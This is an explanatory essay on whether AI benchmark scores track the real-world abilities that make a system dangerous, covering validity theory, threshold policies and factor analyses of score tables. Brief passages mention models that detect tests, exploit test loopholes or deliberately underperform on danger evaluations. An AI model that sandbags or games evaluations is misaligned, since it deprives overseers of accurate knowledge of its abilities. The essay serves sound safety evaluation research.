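# Whether AI benchmark scores track the real-world capabilities that make a system dangerous

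## How test scores are used to judge danger

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or hacking puzzles, and the score is usually the share that an AI system gets right. Most benchmarks exist to compare systems. In the last few years, AI companies and governments have also used test scores to judge whether a system has a dangerous capability, which is an ability that would let the system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. The usual example is helping someone make a biological weapon. Other examples are breaking into defended computer networks and speeding up AI research, since faster research could bring the other dangers sooner.

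In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first policy tying safeguards to judgements of how dangerous a model is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies, which all rely to some degree on the assumption that a higher test score means a greater ability to do harm.

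### Testing by proxy

Developers judge whether an AI system is dangerous by using proxies, which are easier to measure than the thing they want to know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), an account of safety planning at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives a clear example. A developer cannot ethically watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI, but it can check whether the AI helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. In other cases, developers often use a proxy just because the direct test would cost too much.

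Proxies vary considerably in how closely they approximate real-world danger. Multiple-choice questions are easy to run but mostly test knowledge. Human experts can instead mark a system's free-form answers, or testers can give the system tools and have it attempt activities that an attack would require. The most laborious option is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a difficult task with the AI's help than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Shah and colleagues think such trials are most useful when the other proxies leave it unclear how much a system would help a real attacker.

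### From score to harm

To choose a proxy, testers first need a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, and with what help from AI. In the one Anthropic calls CB-1, for example, a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes or obtains a chemical or biological weapon and then deploys it. The weapon is of a known kind and has serious potential for catastrophe. An AI model has CB-1 capabilities if it would significantly help such people do this.

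Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, includes several tests aimed at this threat model. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses multiple-choice questions that include images, while the experts who took it for comparison averaged 0.221. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks that involved planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider any score above 0.80 on these tasks notable.

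Those are high scores, and three inferences separate them from a catastrophe.

One inference is from the score to a skill. It can fail when the marking rewards the wrong thing, as may have happened in another test from the same system card. In that test, a model has to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening and then assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for one pathogen out of ten. But Anthropic is not confident that the marks mean much, because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. The company intends to drop the test. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

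Evaluators also infer from a model's skill how much it would help a particular person. Anthropic had specialists work with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The model also made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and offered yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward, and the actor in CB-1 is almost by definition less able to catch them.

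Whether help from AI makes a harm feasible depends partly on what the actor already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the rungs are the actor's expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. AI can add the same rungs for everybody, but people start from very different heights. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person who has no centrifuges, but it might do rather more for a state that already runs a civilian nuclear programme.

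### Ruling out, ruling in and dating

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a dangerous-capability score, and each needs something different from the test.

The most modest claim that test scores are used to support is that a system is not dangerous yet. If it fails at tasks that any competent attacker could do, it presumably can't carry out the attack. Shah and colleagues call this argument an inability safety case, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The test need not resemble the attack, as long as it requires something the attack also requires. Easy tests therefore work very well. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses, for example, needs no laboratory trial. The argument does require that the testers got the best out of the model. It also assumes that the tasks people find harder are harder for machines too,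 which is not quite true. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current abilities as "jagged", with leading systems managing some hard tasks and failing at others that look simpler.

In biology, test scores can largely no longer show that a model is safe. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026) that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

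Passing a test, however, does not show that a system is dangerous. Only a test that no harmless system could pass would show that, and no exam comes close. The virology scores above exceeded Anthropic's own marks for notable performance, yet the company concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, and it says that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. In practice, Anthropic stops claiming that the danger is absent and applies the safeguards as if it were present, which seems a sensible precaution but does not measure the danger.

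The most ambitious use of test scores is to predict when a danger will arrive. The best-known trend used for this comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimated each AI system's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, puts the number of tasks at 228 and the horizon of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 4 minutes. For o3, a leading model of 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of about 110 minutes. They also found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A working month is about 10,000 minutes, so at that rate, going from o3 to month-long tasks would take six and a half doublings,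 or a little under four years. Kwa and colleagues say AI will reach month-long tasks within five years, but only in software and only if their results carry over to real work.

A trend line can forecast when a score will reach a level considered dangerous. That forecast gives the date of the danger only if the score then reflects the same real-world skill as it does now. If systems improve faster at the test than at real-world tasks, the forecast will be too early, however smooth the curve is, because the curve is based only on test scores.

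### Two meanings of "track"

When people say that a benchmark tracks a real ability, they may mean only that systems with higher scores are more capable. Or they may also mean that a particular score, such as 0.6, corresponds to something definite that a system can do in the world. A ranking can show that one system is more capable than another, but not whether either is capable enough to be dangerous.

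Some decisions require only knowing which models are more capable than others. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, lets general benchmarks help determine whether a new version of a model has improved enough over the last one to need a fresh danger assessment. Deciding that a model has crossed a danger threshold requires knowing how capable it is, not just how it ranks. Estimating when a model will cross the threshold requires this too, and the relationship between scores and skill must also stay the same for years.

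Even the ranking of systems is unreliable when their scores are close. Anthropic recently updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is surely right, and small gaps in such tables are best read as ties. The gap between either model and the experts, who scored 0.221, is too large to treat as a tie.

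### Thresholds and safety margins

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Shah and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer starts from threat models and picks the level at which access to the system would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The developer then maps that level to a score on proxy tests. They admit this is hard. For a threshold such as "can meaningfully help an amateur build a bioweapon", somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

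Developers test models only occasionally, and models keep improving between tests, so developers leave a margin. They set the pass mark at a score that suggests the model is still some distance short of the threshold. They may express this distance in months or in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model that shows why a margin is necessary and how large it should be. They place danger on a single scale and suppose that tests detect a level of danger at some rate r, the tests' sensitivity. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. In their model a system never passes a test for a danger it lacks, so the estimate can fall short of the truth but never exceed it. When r is constant,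 the chance that the tests have registered a given threshold, once the system's true level lies a distance d beyond it, is

1 − exp(−r × d).

When a system crosses the threshold, d is zero and so is the chance of detection, so the tests always detect the crossing late. The remedy is to place an alarm a distance b below the real threshold. By the same formula, the probability that the alarm goes off before the crossing is 1 − exp(−r × b). For a 90% chance, b has to be about 2.3 divided by r. If the tests are half as sensitive, b must double. Nobody knows r precisely for real tests, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

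The April 2026 version of Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and uses "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to them. An "alert threshold" is meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also move the threshold after a model has reached it, if further analysis finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when the test turns out to be a poor proxy, but it means that a score alone commits Google to little more than an investigation. For automated AI research, Google may consider how much its models are speeding up its own research as well as their test results.

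Anthropic has found such levels easier to write down than to apply. An older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that the preset levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Williams and Freund recount that one reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a motive not to declare one crossed.

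Recent decisions rest on judgement at least as much as on cut-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, the next level up, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It does so because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. When Anthropic reached the same decision on Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have changed it. The decision was the same for both models although graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

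### Do scores run high or low?

Some people think test scores make AI look more dangerous than it is. Musheno's essay for CSIS comes closest to this position. Musheno argues that an impressive skill is dangerous only if it weakens something that was actually holding an actor back. In biology, much of what holds people back is physical: materials, equipment, and repeated laboratory work. A written test measures none of these. Musheno acknowledges that the argument is much weaker for hacking, where the whole operation takes place on computers.

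Others worry that scores understate what models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Testers may also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times with changes such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step. An attacker who has months to work may find improvements that a developer's testers missed.

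These two complaints mostly concern different inferences, though they are often set against each other. The worry about low scores is about inferring a model's skill from its score, while the worry about high scores is mainly about inferring harm from that skill. The same score can therefore understate what a model knows about viruses and overstate what a novice could do with that knowledge.

Another view is that one general ability drives both benchmark scores and dangerous skills. Statisticians speak of a general factor when a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Bova and colleagues make a related simplification when they put all danger on one scale, though mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. Anthropic relies on something like this view in practice. Its first reason for treating Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model is that the model is generally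 more capable than earlier ones the company already treated that way. If the view is right, ordinary benchmarks in mathematics or coding could rank systems by danger fairly well, and much of the spending on special tests would be unnecessary. The jaggedness that Bengio and colleagues describe counts against it, as does Musheno's observation that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so hacking ability may be well ahead of other abilities. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show how capable a system must be before it puts a weapon within an amateur's reach.

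## What makes a test valid, and how the link to danger can break

Psychologists have long had to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how to do this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a "construct" as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and reveal in their test performance. To validate a test as a measure of a construct, a psychologist has to show that the construct explains the scores better than rival explanations do.

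Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) That result is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. They therefore add results that fit anxiety but not ambition: X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

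Dangerous-capability scores need the same treatment. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is a fact about its answers. The claim that it could help an undergraduate make a weapon is an interpretation of that score and needs several kinds of evidence.

### The evidence for a virology test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on working out why an experiment has gone wrong.

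Content validity is the degree to which the questions cover what the tester cares about. Cronbach and Meehl would establish it by defining all the relevant tasks and sampling from them systematically. The test covers troubleshooting in virology well, since virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but it is a poor sample of everything a person must do to make and release a pathogen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the test as a measure of knowledge rather than of end-to-end misuse, and notes that it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The developer also left out the 172 of 279 questions that include images. Under the design principles in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, past bioterrorist attempts should inform the threat model, and the tasks should sample a range of relevant skills.

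Criterion validity is how well scores match an outcome that people already accept as the standard. Psychologists call it concurrent if they collect the outcome at about the same time as the score, and predictive if the outcome comes later. The test need not resemble the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For the virology test, the outcome of interest is a successful attack, so researchers have to substitute harmless laboratory work. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes how SecureBio checks AI-written protocols in real laboratories, and other groups have run trials with novices doing laboratory work.

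If the test measures what it should, its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, a property called convergent validity. Two natural comparisons are the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority, and ProtocolQA, a set of 82 multiple-choice questions about how to fix laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. Agreement among the three would be encouraging but rather weak evidence of validity, because general skill at written tests would also produce it.

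Discriminant validity is the opposite requirement, that a test's scores should not correlate with scores on tests of something else. This requirement is hard to apply to AI models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model built for work on computer code roughly matched human experts on the virology and pathogen tests, which nobody would expect of a human programmer. The model may have learned a good deal of virology in training, or the questions may reward some general skill at answering questions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

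External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other settings. A test question states the problem in words and includes the details that matter, whereas a novice at a lab bench has to notice that the cells look wrong, decide what to tell the AI, and carry out its advice by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of capabilities and threats, warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a working laboratory.

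### Is it the test or the conclusion that is valid?

Later psychologists disagreed about what all this evidence supports. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the different kinds into a single concept of validity. He argued that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. On this view, the same virology score can be good evidence that a model knows more than its predecessor but poor evidence that it has crossed the CB-1 threshold.

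Messick names two ways for an interpretation of test scores to fail. The test may be too narrow and omit part of the construct, as a written test omits hands-on work. Or the scores may depend on something unrelated to the construct, which can raise or lower them. A mathematics exam with long passages of text is too hard for poor readers, and a question whose format gives away the answer is too easy for anyone who spots the clue. Similarly, an AI model scores below its knowledge if it refuses to discuss viruses or garbles the required answer format, and it may score above its knowledge if it saw the questions in training.

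When a criterion study is impossible, Messick lets the tester rely more on the other evidence, provided there is a compelling argument that this evidence justifies using the test. Anyone testing for bioweapons skill is roughly in that position.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) describes the dispute as a disagreement over whether validity is a property of instruments, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, or of inferences, as Messick holds. On the causal account, researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers, and correlations with other tests are irrelevant.

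Tests of danger have difficulty meeting this standard. Danger depends partly on the user, so it cannot be an attribute inside the system that causes its answers, though knowledge of virology might be. The standard is difficult to meet even for narrower attributes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied it to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The paper tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain 81 models' responses to 398 requests, and found that it did not explain them well. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text was clearly better at predicting responses that had been held back. According to the paper, the overall score can still rank models, but it does not show that one model is safer in any particular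 respect.

Messick's version seems more useful for decisions about thresholds, because developers use one score for several purposes and it may support only some of them. But Borsboom's question is worth asking first, because a score that blends several abilities doesn't reflect a single skill that could be forecast.

### What benchmark makers check

Most makers of AI benchmarks collect little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small AI model, cut these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how it defined the ability, what tasks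 and scoring it used, and what it claimed. Reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers twice. Agreement between the two readings, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the figure that matters most for judging danger.

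Such a check can catch problems that the test alone does not reveal. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict success on similar problems with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

The review is a limited guide to dangerous-capability tests because it records only what authors wrote down, and a good test can have a poor write-up. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found them not much better. Of these, 81% tested only for known risks that their makers had specified in advance, and only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones.

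### A gap in coverage

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked content validity on a much larger scale. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the accompanying Code of Practice lists capabilities and behavioural tendencies that developers should assess. The researchers gathered 194,955 benchmark questions and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one with whichever of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies it tested. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also labelled, agreement between the model's capability labels and the experts', again corrected for chance, was 0.75.

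By this count, no question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research autonomously. Offensive hacking had 31 questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Most of those came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the researchers treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

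The finding comes from six sets of questions, mostly on general knowledge, common sense and social bias, but people have since overstated it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), for instance, reports zero coverage of these capabilities across the entire public benchmark corpus. Prandi and colleagues deliberately excluded coding and mathematics tests, although coding tests are probably the closest that widely used benchmarks come to AI research. They acknowledge that they also left out specialist evaluations by organisations such as METR. The zeros show that ordinary exams contain no questions about losing control of AI. They do not show that nobody tests for it, or that exam scores fail to predict such abilities, since an exam could work like the employer's block test and predict a skill that none of its questions cover.

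### How a smooth score can hide a jump

Even a test that measures every skill perfectly can mislead if causing harm takes many steps in a row. When a system succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing them all is pⁿ. With ten steps, the results look like this:

| Success rate at each step | Average across steps | Chance of completing all ten |
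|---|---|---|
| All ten at 80% | 80% | 11% |
| All ten at 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Nine at 95%, one at 5% | 86% | 3% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 5% | 89.6% | 4.6% |
| Nine at 95%, one at 50% | 90.5% | 32% |

If a system goes from 80% to 95% on every step, its average rises by 15 points and its chance of finishing rises more than fivefold. If it goes from 95% to 99% on nine steps but stays stuck on the tenth, it remains nearly harmless. The last two rows are worrying because their averages differ by less than a point, yet the chance of success is about seven times higher in the bottom row, where the system improved at the one step that had been stopping the attack. Averages can even rank systems in the wrong order, since a system at 80% on every step is more likely to finish than one that averages 86% with a single weak step.

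Independence between steps is a strong assumption. The overall chance of success always equals the product of each step's chance *given that the earlier steps succeeded*, but testers who measure steps separately do not know these conditional chances. Suppose half of all attempts succeed at every step because the user is competent, while the other half have an independent 60% chance at each step. The average at every step is still 80%, but just over half of all attempts succeed, instead of the 11% implied by independence. Without any assumption about how the ten steps are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

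Retries change the result too. If a system can retry a failed step once, an 80% chance of success on that step becomes 96%, and the chance of completing ten such steps is 66%. A third try raises that to 92%. But these figures hold only if the system detects each failure and every try has an independent chance of success. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that standard test theory treats errors as random, whereas AI models make systematic errors, triggered by such things as the phrasing of a question. A model that lacks the knowledge for a step may fail however often it retries. Retrying is also more practical for some tasks than others. A hacker can guess passwords quickly unless the defenders notice, whereas repeating a failed cell culture can take weeks.

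An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether there are alternative routes. Jo and Wilson draw on educational testing to distinguish "AND" tasks, which require every skill, as in the table, from "OR" tasks, which require any one of several. Real attacks are likely to mix the two. If an attacker has five independent ways past the weak step, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 23%, and the chance of completing the attack in the third row rises from 3% to 14%.

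Caban applies the same multiplication to the testing process. If a test of AI agents loses 30% of its valid signal in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulated environment and 25% in the marking, 42% of the signal is left. Caban presents this as a heuristic, which is about right, because errors at different stages can also cancel out. For example, a simulation may be too difficult and the marking too generous.

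### When people aim at the score

Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can affect benchmarks.

Regressional Goodhart is the tendency for choosing by score to select for luck as well as ability. On a test of about 100 questions, such as the text-only part of the virology test, the score of a model that would average 50% in the long run has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If a developer trains ten equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will overstate the model's ability by nearly 8 points on average, or by less if the versions tend to miss the same questions.

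Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range of scores breaks down far outside it. People who score high on a virology test have presumably spent years in the laboratory, since that is how people learn to troubleshoot experiments. Leading models score more than twice as high as the experts but have never done laboratory work, so their scores are not evidence of the hands-on skill that a virologist with the same score would probably have.

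In the causal variant, the score and the skill normally rise together because they share a cause, but then somebody raises the score directly. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a likely case. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from it in GPT-4's training, and Bean and colleagues report that performance falls significantly on a new set of similar questions. Training on the old questions probably raised scores more than it improved mathematical skill.

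In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but on a danger test the cost of safeguards may lead them to prefer a low one. A developer could train a model to refuse anything that resembles a virology exam, which would lower its score without reducing its knowledge. Refusals can be a poor guide to what a model can produce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, on which they poorly predicted how risky the models' protein sequences were. A model could also be the one exploiting the measure, if it recognised a test and deliberately underperformed. Optimisation can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is, as practising the questions does, or less dangerous, as trained refusals and deliberate failure do.

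### What an imperfect test can still predict

A test can fall short in most of these ways and still be worth running. Messick (1990) wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is weak evidence that a system reasons like a human expert, but reasonable evidence that it can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. Showing that the olympiad is a bad test of reasoning does not refute the second claim. The paper adds that a new training method that improves results on several benchmarks tends to help on new real-world tasks too.

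Biosecurity researchers have debated whether their own benchmarks are valid. Critics say that benchmarks miss the bottlenecks real attackers face, so only trials in real laboratories can show how much AI helps. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* grants that such trials would be the strongest evidence, but it also counts benchmarks as evidence and ranks theoretical arguments lowest.

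How much an imperfect test can do depends on the question. Suppose that scores and real skill follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. The chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also the more skilled is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.9 gives 86%. These percentages help in deciding which model to examine first, but they concern only the ranking. The correlation would be the same if every model's real skill were far lower.

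To get from a ranking to a level, testers have to calibrate scores against outcomes. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show how this can go well. People first judged heat by touch and found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with them. They came to trust the mercury more than touch because samples of the same material always melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists could eventually explain why. A benchmark might likewise become more trusted than the expert judgement first used to support it. But people could check the thermometer against touch as often as they liked, whereas testers of dangerous capabilities have had very few chances to compare a score with what happened.

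## Statistics on score tables: the evidence for one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results in 1904, and psychologists have since summarised it with a general factor. If AI models also have a general factor, and if dangerous skills depend on it, then a score in mathematics or coding is some evidence of how dangerous a model is. Researchers can look for a general factor using only ordinary benchmark scores, which are plentiful, but they need tests of weapons and hacking knowledge to find out whether dangerous skills depend on it.

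### From a table of scores to one component

Take eight invented models and two benchmarks, each with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Chemistry | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 70 |
| F | 70 | 80 |
| G | 80 | 70 |
| H | 80 | 80 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that spreads the models out the most. It first puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both columns here have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 25.5, so model A's two scores of 20 become −1.18. Each column now has a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks, which is 2.

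The correlation between the columns is the average, across models, of the product of each model's two standardised scores, which is 0.96. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the two scores that has the largest possible variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. For two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights are both 0.71 and the variance of the sum is 1 + r, or 1.96. This sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 1.96 out of 2, or 98%, of the total variance. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is here the difference between a model's two scores, and it accounts for the other 2%.

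With k benchmarks that all correlate with one another at r, the first component again weights them equally, and its share is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

If every pair among ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.68, the first principal component explains 71% of the variance in scores, and each of the other nine explains about 3%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component's share would still be 1/k for k benchmarks, which is 10% for ten benchmarks and 25% for four. A given percentage is therefore weaker evidence for one general ability when the table has fewer benchmarks.

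Factor analysis starts from the same correlations but adds a hypothesis about where they come from. It supposes that each standardised score is the sum of a hidden factor, multiplied by that benchmark's "loading", and a remainder specific to the benchmark:

score = loading × factor + remainder.

If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If every pair of ten benchmarks correlates at 0.68 and the loadings are equal, each loading is the square root of 0.68, or 0.82, and the factor accounts for 68% of the variance. The first component accounts for slightly more, 71%, because it is a weighted sum of the scores and so includes some of the remainders. To decide how many factors or components are real, researchers often run a parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the factors or components that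 are larger than chance would produce.

Even if general ability explains around 70% of the variance in scores, models with the same general ability can still differ considerably in a particular skill. If a dangerous skill had a loading of 0.82, its standard deviation among such models would be 57% as large as among models in general. And if two benchmarks correlate at 0.68, then of two models, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other only about 74% of the time.

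### One factor or three

Early studies found more than one dimension in benchmark scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and extracted three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variance among 77 models on eight benchmarks.

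This challenges a general factor less than it seems to. Ruan and colleagues' first component alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues had rotated their factors, a routine step that spreads the variance more evenly to make each factor easier to interpret. Even so, the rotated factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51. Their tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, which by the formula above implies that an unrotated first component would account for at least 58% of the variance. Twenty-nine AI models are also very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

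Later samples are larger and mostly point to one factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered 591 openly available models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, comparable tests correlate at only 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. However, nine of the 12 tests were parts of the same exam collection, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. A wider range of tests would probably have produced a weaker general factor.

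*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. This factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

The research group Epoch AI compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks, using only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test does.

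But in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports a component analysis in which the first component explained only about half the variance. The analysis included tests of computer use, video understanding and the factory-building game Factorio. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the others, but it suggests that the size of the general factor depends heavily on which tests are in the table, and that ten exams would yield a larger factor than five exams, two video tests and three games.

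### Is the general factor weakening?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that models have become more specialised, based on a component analysis of successive groups of models. The analysis used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and two levels of mathematics. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 80% for seven models from the following six months and to 64% for four models released after that.

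The 64% figure is very weak evidence. With only four models and four benchmarks, random scores would give a first component of roughly 60%, because so few points nearly always line up along some direction. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Three of the four benchmarks were also close to saturation by late 2024, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. When scores bunch up near the maximum, small chance differences determine the ranking, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are still correlated. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component stayed above 90%.

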